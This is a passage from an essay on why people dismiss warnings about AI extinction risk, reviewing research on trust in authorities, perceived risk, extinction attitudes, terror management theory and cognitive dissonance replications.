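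Giddens's point that nobody can completely opt out of expert systems applies to AI too. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) points out that members of the public often encounter AI without knowing it and cannot assess whether it is trustworthy. They depend on laws, penalties and safeguards to keep AI acceptable, and Knowles and Richards think they have good reason to distrust AI where these are missing. Hundreds of millions of people have since chosen to use chatbots, but refusing to use one does not make a person any safer from an AI that escapes its developer.

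People can depend on the authorities without having confidence in them, however. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, sounded resigned rather than reassured about AI when he told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but this shows what they want from the government, not what they expect. A better measure of confidence would be whether they think anyone would stop a dangerous system in time.

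*Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* treats trust as a condition for tolerating dependence on others. If that is right, people who depend on leaders they distrust should already be uneasy, and a warning about AI would confirm their view of the world rather than challenge it.

### Whether reliance dulls attention

Confidence in leaders could make people pay less attention to warnings, even if the warnings don't conflict with their beliefs. The psychologists Shepherd and Kay (2012) proposed in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* that people who feel they don't understand an issue feel dependent on the government, which leads them to trust it more and then to avoid information that might damage that trust. The proposal draws on compensatory control, the theory that people who feel less control over their lives put more faith in outside sources of order.

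In the first of five studies by Shepherd and Kay, 48 Canadian students read about two obscure kinds of fusion power, in either plain language or technical jargon. Those who read the jargon trusted the government's energy agencies more to manage the technology (6.31 versus 5.39 on a nine-point scale). A second study, of 46 students reading about biofuel, had a similar result, which a feeling of dependence seemed to partly explain.

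Shepherd and Kay's next two studies looked at whether people avoid information. In the first, they told 163 Americans that their country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. People who found energy management complicated were keener to avoid bad news about oil, but only if they had read the 40-year version. In the second, 197 Americans read a simple or complex account of the economy in early 2011. Among those the recession had affected most, the complex account reduced interest in articles with gloomy or ambiguous titles but not in articles with cheerful ones. Among those least affected, it increased interest in the gloomy articles.

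The fifth study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians. The complex account of the economy raised trust in the government from 3.66 to 4.94 out of nine. It also raised the wish to avoid economic news from 2.40 to 3.12 out of seven, which is below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still preferred to know.

These results are fragile because the samples were small, and several only just reached statistical significance. Jargon may also have made people think that experts were handling the subject, which would be a reasonable inference rather than a defence against anxiety. Shepherd and Kay later reported, in *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (2014), that people became less inclined to learn about the economic crisis and the BP oil spill when they saw the government as competent and able to act.

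None of this work was about AI. Trust is also a link in the chain, and most Americans say they lack it in this case. The chain might describe the 24% who have at least some trust in AI company leaders, but we would need new evidence to apply it to people who rely on the authorities while distrusting them.

*Trust in authorities becomes particularly important when it comes to risk preparedness*, a summary from CARISMAND, a European project on culture and disasters, describes a Dutch study of trust in flood protection. People with high trust thought floods were less likely and would be less severe, and this made them less willing to protect themselves. A German study found the same pattern. But a Dutch household that leaves flooding to the engineers may be making a sensible decision because the dikes are good, and relying on them is a mistake only if the protection is worse than people think.

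### Trust and perceived risk

People who trust the authorities generally see less danger. *Perception of Hazards*, a much-cited study by Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), suggested that this is true only when people know little about the hazard. They asked 91 people to rate 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge and their trust in the managing authorities. Trust and perceived risk were strongly correlated for unfamiliar hazards, but not significantly for familiar ones. If so, trust should matter a great deal in the case of AI.

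A much larger replication, *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024), contradicts this. In it, 1,070 people rated 33 hazards, which ranged from bicycles to nuclear weapons but did not include AI. For each standard deviation increase in trust, perceived risk was 0.16 standard deviations lower. The link was slightly stronger among people who felt they knew more, the reverse of the original finding. In an unplanned analysis, the link was also slightly stronger among people who felt they lacked personal control (0.13 compared with 0.10).

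The overall link is weak enough to support Sjöberg's view that trust in the people in charge explains little of perceived risk. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* also reports this view. The correlations don't show whether trust or lack of worry comes first. People may worry less because they trust the regulators, or they may trust the regulators because they have seen nothing to worry about.

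*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found a stronger link. Americans who trusted governments more saw less risk from AI (a correlation of −0.31) and were less keen to slow its development (−0.28). Those who trusted AI companies more also saw less risk (−0.39). This looks like evidence that trust makes people complacent.

The result is different when people with similar trust in companies and in the technology itself are compared. For this, the researchers used a broader measure of trust in government, which included the belief that governments have the power to regulate AI. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with 0.23 standard deviations *more* support for slowing development, while the same increase in trust in companies went with 0.27 less. Believing that a government can regulate AI may therefore give people a reason to demand regulation. Perceived risk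 predicted support better than either kind of trust. When the researchers added it, its figure was 0.49 and the figure for trust in government fell to 0.16.

### The case that civilisation handles such problems badly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, thinks people are wrong to assume that the authorities have serious problems under control. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he asks when an outsider should expect society to have found and fixed a problem. He thinks errors in share prices are hard to find because anyone who spots one can make money by trading on it. There is no such reward for spotting most social problems.

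He gives three reasons why problems persist. The people who could solve a problem may gain nothing from doing so, the people making decisions may be unable to get information that others have, or the system may be broken in so many places that nobody can fix it alone. These match the claims about will, understanding and coordination. In one of his examples, American hospitals gave fat through a drip to babies who could not digest food. They used a soybean-oil formula that could damage the liver, although doctors in Boston had begun treating babies with a fish-oil alternative in 2004. The US regulator approved the alternative in 2018, the year after the book appeared.

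That delay supports Yudkowsky's point about slowness, but it also shows the system correcting itself. He chose his examples because they were failures, so they cannot show how often society fails. His argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a company that prevents an AI catastrophe cannot charge everyone it saves.

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explains why leaders might wait too long even if they would act in an acknowledged emergency. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, since everyone knows that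 everyone else has heard it. He argues that no event would do this for AI, partly because even leading scientists can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright, for example, said that powered flight was fifty years away two years before he and his brother achieved it.

The essay looks partly out of date, because nobody needs to feel foolish for raising the dangers of AI when company leaders publicly call for a slowdown. But those leaders and the president have not agreed on whether to slow down, so there is still no signal about AI that everyone treats as a reason to act.

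### Ozone, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Leaders have handled some dangerous technologies well. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls.

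All four claims held in this case. Governments had authority over a small number of manufacturers, and chemists understood the mechanism well enough. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support limits as substitutes became feasible. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. AI differs most in what countries would give up. A government could replace the gas in its refrigerators without falling behind a military rival, but it might fall behind if it limited AI.

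Aviation shows what regulators can achieve by learning from accidents. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Yet regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash in October 2018, and grounded it only after a second crash five months later brought the death toll to 346. This method works because the industry survives each accident, so it offers little help with an accident from which humanity could not recover.

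Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison in scale. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and no country has used one in war since 1945. This is an achievement, but 81 years is a short record for judging the risk of a rare event. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year throughout, the chance of getting through the whole period without one would still have been 44%.

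The period also includes several near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Optimists can cite this as a case where a competent person was in charge, though pessimists can reply that a different officer might have reported an attack.

A near miss shows that one safeguard failed and another worked, but not how reliable the second one was. Suppose there had been ten such incidents, each with a 10% chance of leading to war. The chance of surviving all ten would be 35%, so survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. If each incident had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of survival would have been about one in a thousand. The record is therefore good reason to reject the most extreme pessimism about nuclear safeguards, but it does not rule out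 a risk that few people would knowingly accept.

### Appeals to the belief in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is an almost pure example of the second belief PauseAI describes, because it relies on one man to have the authority, understanding and will. Even if Trump is as capable as he says, the protection would last only until the next president took office, and a president's intelligence does not constrain a rival government.

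On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

The Accord addresses more of the belief than Trump's remark did. Outside auditors could improve understanding, and a shared commitment could make each company less afraid that the others will cut corners. But a company that breaks the commitment faces no legal penalty, and all six signatories are American. Supporters can point out that the Montreal Protocol also began modestly. Its 1987 text required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a phase-out. But that treaty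 was binding on the countries that ratified it. Americans seem to want binding rules for AI too. In the Quinnipiac University Poll published the day after the signing, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

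## The belief that one's own life will go on

PauseAI's third belief is that people and their children will grow old. It combines two expectations, and a warning about extinction brings in another that PauseAI leaves out. Someone might expect that:

1. she will not die soon;
2. her children will outlive her and have full lives;
3. humanity will continue after everyone now alive has died.

A person can hold one of these expectations without the others. A childless woman of ninety who leaves her paintings to a museum has given up the first and never had the second, but her bequest makes little sense unless people will still visit the museum after her death.

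### Scheffler's asteroid

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler designed a thought experiment that keeps the first expectation but removes the third. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death, since he doesn't believe that anyone survives death personally. He says he normally takes this continuation for granted even though he knows that human life could end suddenly at any time, which makes it a good example of a background assumption.

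Scheffler thinks most people would be dismayed by the asteroid, even though they would already be dead when it hit, and that many of their projects would seem less worth pursuing. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have reason to lose heart, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only for a short time.

The asteroid also kills the listener's children, so some of the dismay concerns the second expectation. To separate that expectation from the third, Scheffler borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone lives out a natural life but nobody can have any more children. He thinks this would still cause widespread despair. By contrast, people don't treat the fact that everyone now alive will eventually die as a crisis. He concludes that, in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our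 own, because losing it would do more to stop us from valuing anything else.

Mark Johnston, who reviewed the published lectures in Boston Review, objects that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than those things. Nobody could love their family without oxygen or the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to say the Big Bang matters more to them than their family. He also thinks Scheffler's comparison is unfair, because it describes the end of humanity vividly and the deaths of loved ones only in the abstract. In the fairer choice he suggests, either a bomb kills everyone you care about in an hour, or they live out their natural lives and humanity ends afterwards. Many parents would surely choose the second.

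Johnston adds that food, music and conversation are worth enjoying whatever happens later. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, makes a similar point with the example of a sculptor carving ice for a one-night exhibition. If she learns that humanity has become infertile, she has no good reason to think less of her sculpture, because the same guests will still admire it before it melts. Timmerman believes that most people's careers and hobbies are mainly for the benefit of people who already exist.

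Scheffler says that by "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, and that conjectures about such strange situations are hard to verify. Surveys would be needed to find out how many people share his attitudes.

### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber used a test adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can agree on the order, so it is more informative to ask whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to 100%. People who think mainly about the victims should say the first step is worse, because it kills four times as many people, while those who think mainly about humanity's future should say the second is, because only extinction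 rules out a recovery.

Schubert and colleagues asked this question of people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, and gave different groups different versions of the scenario. The table shows how many thought the second step was worse.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
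| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

In the basic version, most people were thinking about the deaths. A short reminder about the future changed many answers, which suggests that people had overlooked the third expectation more than they had rejected it as unimportant.

The sterility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world. Nobody dies in it, yet fewer than half of the British participants thought the loss of humanity's future was the larger step. In the American sample, sterility made no statistically significant difference. These results give little support to the idea that most people share Scheffler's priorities, but they don't refute him. Making 80% of people infertile would also be terrible for those who wanted children, and a participant could give that great weight while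 still caring about the future.

Schubert and colleagues also tested people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the basic version after ranking the outcomes as expected, 24 thought the second step was worse. This is very different from the public's response, though the sample is small. An advocate who says that humanity's whole future is at stake may therefore be describing a loss that the listener hasn't thought about. PauseAI talks about listeners and their children, which is closer to what most people have in mind.

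People seem to regard human extinction as possible. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. About two-thirds of participants in each country said extinction would be bad, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. When Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

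A parent who means the 5% figure literally should think there is a real chance that her children will not grow old. But the figure may play little part in her thinking. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. These participants then set a much lower threshold for extinction than others did (a median of 9.5% instead of 20%), but they were no more inclined to put extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education. People may estimate a probability when a researcher asks for one but decide what matters in some other way. They may also reasonably think that helping people who are suffering now comes first.

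### What a 10% risk does to one person's prospects

In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. MyJoyOnline reported that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models "low" but worried about future models that could improve themselves.

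Individuals can put such a risk in perspective by comparing it with their risk of dying from other causes. Life tables give the probability of dying within a year at each age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, for example, shows that a newborn American boy had about a 0.6% chance of dying before his first birthday at 2023 death rates. Combining ten consecutive annual figures gives a ten-year risk, which at recent American death rates is roughly 0.15% for a child of 5, 2% for a 30-year-old and 75% for an 85-year-old.

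Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, independent of other causes of death. A 30-year-old with a 98% chance of surviving ordinary causes then has a 0.98 × 0.9 = 88.2% chance of surviving the decade, and an 11.8% risk of death. For an 85-year-old with a 25% chance of surviving ordinary causes, the chance of surviving the decade is 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5%, and the risk of death is 77.5%.

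| Age now | Ordinary ten-year risk of death | Risk with a 10% chance of catastrophe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 10.1% | nearly 70 times |
| 30 | 2% | 11.8% | about 6 times |
| 85 | 75% | 77.5% | 1.03 times |

The catastrophe is equally likely in each row. It raises the 85-year-old's risk of dying by only 2.5 percentage points because he would probably have died anyway. It raises the 30-year-old's risk by 9.8 points, to almost six times her ordinary risk of 2%. She would also lose many more years of life. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe would raise her risk by half, to about 3%, while his would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

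The 30-year-old can accept Hubinger's estimate and still believe she will probably reach 40, because her chance of doing so is 88%. At current death rates, about six in ten Americans her age would reach 80. If the 10% risk recurred in each of the next five decades, she would have only a 59% chance of avoiding a catastrophe (0.9⁵), and her chance of reaching 80 would fall to about 35%. Her belief that she will probably grow old would then be false. However, Hubinger's figure covers only one decade, and the risk in later decades could be much lower if engineers learned how to control advanced AI.

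The life table is also based on deaths that have already happened, whereas Hubinger's estimate is his personal judgement about something that has never happened. A 30-year-old who thinks the true figure is 0.1% has almost no reason to revise her expectations.

### Unrealistic optimism

A 30-year-old who hears the 10% figure and still feels sure of a long life might be showing what psychologists call unrealistic optimism, the tendency to judge one's own chance of a bad outcome to be lower than the evidence allows. In the classic study, published in 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than others to have a heart attack before 40 and more likely to live past 80. Any one student might have been right, but the group as a whole was too optimistic,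 because the students' chances could not, on average, be better than the class average.

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that much of this apparent optimism is a statistical artefact. If 5 students in a class of 100 will get a disease, and all 100 know their own fate, the 95 healthy students will correctly say that their risk is below average, and the other five will correctly say that theirs is above it. If they answer on a scale from −3 to +3, with the healthy students choosing −1 and the others +3, the average is −0.8. The class looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. For the average to be zero, the five would each have to answer +19, which the scale doesn't allow.

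Sampling can have the same effect. If 5% of a large population will get the disease, a researcher who picks 20 people at random has a 36% chance of picking no one who will get it. All 20 could then truthfully say they are safer than average. Harris and Hahn also pointed out that people tend to overestimate how common rare misfortunes are. Someone who overestimates the average person's risk, but knows she has no family history of the disease, can reasonably judge herself safer than average.

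If the artefact explains the results, they should depend on how rare an event is as well as on whether it is pleasant, so people should seem pessimistic about rare good events. Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus found this pattern in 2004, although they attributed it to people thinking about their own chances and neglecting everyone else's. Weinstein and others have replied that the criticism applies mainly to comparisons with other people. Researchers can avoid it by comparing a person's estimate with what happens to her, or with a good estimate of her individual risk.

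Comparing one's risk with other people's matters little for extinction. A smoker can tell himself that cancer happens to other smokers, but nobody can be safer than others from an event that kills everyone alive. The only people with a lower risk are those likely to die of something else first, such as the 85-year-old. Someone who hears a warning about AI can therefore be unrealistically optimistic only by underestimating the chance of the event or by imagining a smaller disaster that he could survive, perhaps by moving to a remote island.

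No one can show that people underestimate the chance of extinction, because the correct figure is unknown. The best available comparison is with specialists. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk whose median estimate for this century was 6%, almost the same as the American public's 5%. By that standard, the public's stated estimates are not noticeably optimistic, though people's background assumptions could still be more hopeful than their answers.

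### Terror management theory

People may also reject warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death. The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that humans, unlike other animals, know that they will die, and that much of culture exists to make this knowledge bearable. Religions offer literal immortality, while nations, families and works of art offer a symbolic kind, the sense that something of oneself will last.

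In the 1980s, the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned Becker's idea into terror management theory. According to the theory, people manage the fear of death by holding on to a worldview that gives life meaning and to the self-esteem that comes from living up to it. They use two kinds of defence:

- **Proximal defences** deal with conscious thoughts of death. People distract themselves, tell themselves that they are healthy, or put death off to the distant future.
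- **Distal defences** begin when the thought has left awareness but is still easily triggered. People become more attached to their worldview and harsher towards those who threaten it, even when the threat has no logical connection with death.

A warning about AI would trigger the proximal defences first. A listener might decide the danger is decades away, or change the subject. Distal defences would come later and might appear as hostility towards critics of the listener's country or religion. Calling scientists cultists while they are still explaining the risk doesn't fit neatly into either stage.

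A warning about extinction also threatens one of the things that, according to the theory, protect people from the fear of death. A dying novelist can take comfort in the thought that people will read her books, but extinction would remove the readers too. PsyPost describes an experiment with 80 participants in which strong believers in a soul agreed less with an article about the end of the world if they had first answered questions designed to make them think about symbolic immortality. That might mean people resist such claims more when they are thinking about what would be lost, but the sample is too small to settle it.

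The main evidence for the theory comes from "mortality salience" experiments, in which researchers remind some participants of death. In the first published study, in 1989, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Arizona to set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Half the judges first wrote about their own deaths. Those judges set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers reasoned that thinking about death had made the judges keener to uphold their moral worldview.

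In most later experiments, participants wrote about death or a neutral topic, did an unrelated task to let thoughts of death fade, and then judged someone who had praised or attacked their worldview. Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 of these experiments in 2010 and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder of death and the response, a fairly large effect for social psychology.

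A large replication project, *Many Labs 4* (2022), then cast doubt on this evidence. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers, and others designed their own version from the published description. The final analysis included 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants. Klein and colleagues found no convincing effect with either procedure.

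Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski disputed this conclusion. They pointed out that some laboratories had tested fewer than the 40 participants per condition required by the plan registered in advance. When they excluded those laboratories, they found an effect where researchers had followed the original authors' advice. Their complaint about procedure was fair, but their result depended on a fraction of the data. Julia Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the results using many combinations of exclusions and statistical assumptions. Most of their analyses favoured no effect, and their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 of a standard deviation.

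Even if the highest of those estimates is correct, a researcher would need almost 1,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An experiment on 22 judges could detect it only by luck. Many small studies may therefore show positive results because researchers published those more readily than negative ones. In a later review of the whole literature, *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, Lihan Chen and colleagues found strong signs of such selection. Correcting for it makes the average effect much smaller than the published one.

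The claim that reminders of death make people defend their worldview is now too uncertain to use as an explanation of how people respond to AI warnings. People may still dislike thinking about death and put it out of their minds. This is a much more modest claim, and it could be true even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

### People who expect the world to end

The belief that life will go on is not universal. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 Americans and found that nearly a third expected the world to end within their lifetime.

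The figure may not be exact for the whole country, because Billet and colleagues recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them. The nonreligious participants felt the end was less close than the religious groups did, so the overall figure depends on each group's share of the sample. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, a summary from the lead author's university, adds that end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age but held steady or rose among evangelicals and Muslims.

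"The end of the world" also meant different things to different people. Matthew Billet, the lead author, told the German broadcaster DW that some meant human extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into something better, or the physical destruction of the planet. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) quotes him as saying that some believers expect a restored earth, "especially for the righteous". Someone who expects to live on in that restored earth still hopes for a future for herself and her children. The share of Americans who doubt they will grow old may therefore be well below a third.

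Billet and colleagues measured five dimensions of these beliefs:

- how close the end is;
- whether humans will cause it;
- whether a god or another supernatural force will cause it;
- how much personal control the believer has over it;
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

They then randomly assigned each participant to consider one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

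People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. According to UC Irvine, the same was true of people who thought humans would cause it, and people who felt they had some personal control over it were also more willing to support such measures. People who expected God to cause it were less supportive, presumably because they saw little point in trying to prevent it.

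People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme measures, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026). The researchers found this puzzling. Perhaps some of these people see drastic government action as part of the upheaval they expect, but the survey did not test that.

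The associations remained after Billet and colleagues controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. But they don't show that a belief about the end of the world causes someone to support action. Someone already frightened of nuclear war may conclude both that the end is near and that governments should do more.

People who thought the end was near took the risks more seriously, which gives the collision argument some support. If people reject warnings because they expect life to go on, those who do not expect it should be more receptive. But the same pattern would appear even if nobody were defending a comforting belief, since anyone who thinks the danger is large has an obvious reason to support action against it.

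## How people respond when a belief is threatened

People who hear a warning about AI often reply that the scientists giving it must be paid to say so. If the third and fourth premises of the collision argument are right, they say this to relieve the discomfort the warning caused. Psychologists have proposed other explanations of why people dismiss bad news. A listener may also have weighed the warning and found it weak.

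Four accounts make different predictions about her:

- If she is reducing cognitive dissonance, she will reject the message or the messenger, and she will do so more firmly the more uncomfortable she is.
- If she is showing solution aversion, she will deny the danger when she dislikes the proposed remedy and accept it more readily when she likes the remedy.
- If she is compensating for a loss of control, she will put more faith in government, God or progress.
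- If she is updating in the ordinary way, she will raise her estimate of the danger by an amount that depends on how far she trusts the experts, whether or not she feels uneasy.

Terror management theory would be a fifth candidate, but the evidence for its central effect is too uncertain to build on.

### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. He called two thoughts dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. A smoker who knows that smoking kills people holds two dissonant thoughts. Festinger thought that this is unpleasant, especially when the thoughts matter to the person, and that people try to relieve the discomfort. The smoker can stop smoking, doubt the medical research, remind himself that smoking keeps his weight down, or decide that a few years of life are not so important. Festinger expected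 people to change whichever thought was easiest to change.

PauseAI applies this to AI by assuming that the warning is easier to reject than the belief it contradicts, because so much else depends on the belief. That is reasonable, but the theory also allows other outcomes. The listener might give up her old belief and join a protest, or she might accept the warning and decide that the end of the world isn't that big a deal, a reaction PauseAI finds surprisingly common. A supporter could count any of these outcomes as evidence for the theory, so a fair test has to specify the outcome in advance and check that discomfort came before it.

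PauseAI reports that most people first respond to the warning with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often sets in only after they have thought about the subject for a long time. If that is right, people who laugh at the warning may not yet have any fear to relieve. A defender of the dissonance explanation can answer that dissonance is milder than fear, more like the irritation of hearing something that doesn't fit. Researchers would then have to show that people who ridicule the warning feel this irritation.

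### From dull tasks to tuition fees

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith ran the best-known experiment on dissonance. They had Stanford students spend an hour on very dull tasks, such as emptying and refilling a tray of spools and turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then paid some students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable they had really found the tasks, from −5 to +5. Those paid $1 to lie gave an average rating of +1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for those who had not lied.

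Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so the well-paid students felt little discomfort about it. The others had lied for almost nothing, and they eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting after all. Each group had only 20 students.

In this design, which psychologists call induced compliance, researchers get people to act against their own opinion and see whether the opinion changes. Later researchers usually varied choice instead of payment. They told some students to write an essay against their own view, and asked others to write it but reminded them that they were free to refuse. Students who were free to refuse cannot explain the essay by saying they had no choice, so they should feel more dissonance and change their minds more.

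*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people, recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers modelled their procedure on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group. In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for a large increase in their university's tuition fees. A comparison group suggested other topics for the university to look into. The table gives the average answers.

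| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued against own view, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued against own view, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on another topic, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions. Students who had argued for the policy supported it about half a point more than the comparison group did, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. Dissonance might explain this, since they had all argued against their own view. They might also have persuaded themselves by thinking of some good arguments, which need not involve any discomfort.

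These results give the third premise some support. Students who argued against their own view felt slightly more uncomfortable and clearly more conflicted than the others. The results fit the fourth premise less well. If discomfort drives people to change their minds, the most uncomfortable students should have moved furthest towards the policy. But among students who argued against their own view and were free to refuse, each extra point of discomfort was associated with 0.28 points less support for it.

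The uneasiest students seem to have held on most firmly to what they already thought. The strength of their opinions would explain both the unease and the resistance more simply than the collision argument does. A student who strongly opposes higher fees will probably dislike writing in favour of them and will also be hard to persuade.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, criticized the replication because the students who were simply instructed still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they may have experienced dissonance too, which would explain why the two groups ended up with the same opinions. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that instructed participants had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had still interpreted as support for the theory.

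Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved cognitive dissonance, because they tested only one way of producing it. But of the roughly one hundred earlier induced-compliance studies they list, none averaged more than 70 people per group, most averaged fewer than 25, and none had a plan registered in advance. As in terror management research, small studies published selectively may have exaggerated the effect. The 1983 experiment reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, several times larger than is typical in social psychology.

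Even a successful replication would have supported PauseAI's argument only indirectly, because the students had acted against their opinions, while most people who hear a warning about AI have only listened. Induced compliance is a better model for someone who builds AI systems for a living and then hears that they are dangerous.

### A prophecy that failed

Research on people whose beliefs are contradicted by events is closer to the collision argument. The classic study is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and thought that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off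 the flood. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to argue that this account is largely false. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had sent two press releases months before the predicted flood, and he lost his university job for trying to convert patients. The group broke up soon after the predicted date passed. In 1955, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. She later became a spiritual teacher, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings defends the prophecy.

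The researchers also interfered with what they were studying. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. An assistant invented a mystical dream in which a man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the dream as independent confirmation of her own message. Kelly adds that later studies of other groups whose prophecies failed mostly did not find what Festinger's team reported. A Baha'i group, for example, lost members, conviction and enthusiasm.

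Kelly accepts that Martin's followers kept their beliefs for a few days after the flood failed to arrive, and found no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. He doubted that flaws in one study do much damage to the idea of dissonance.

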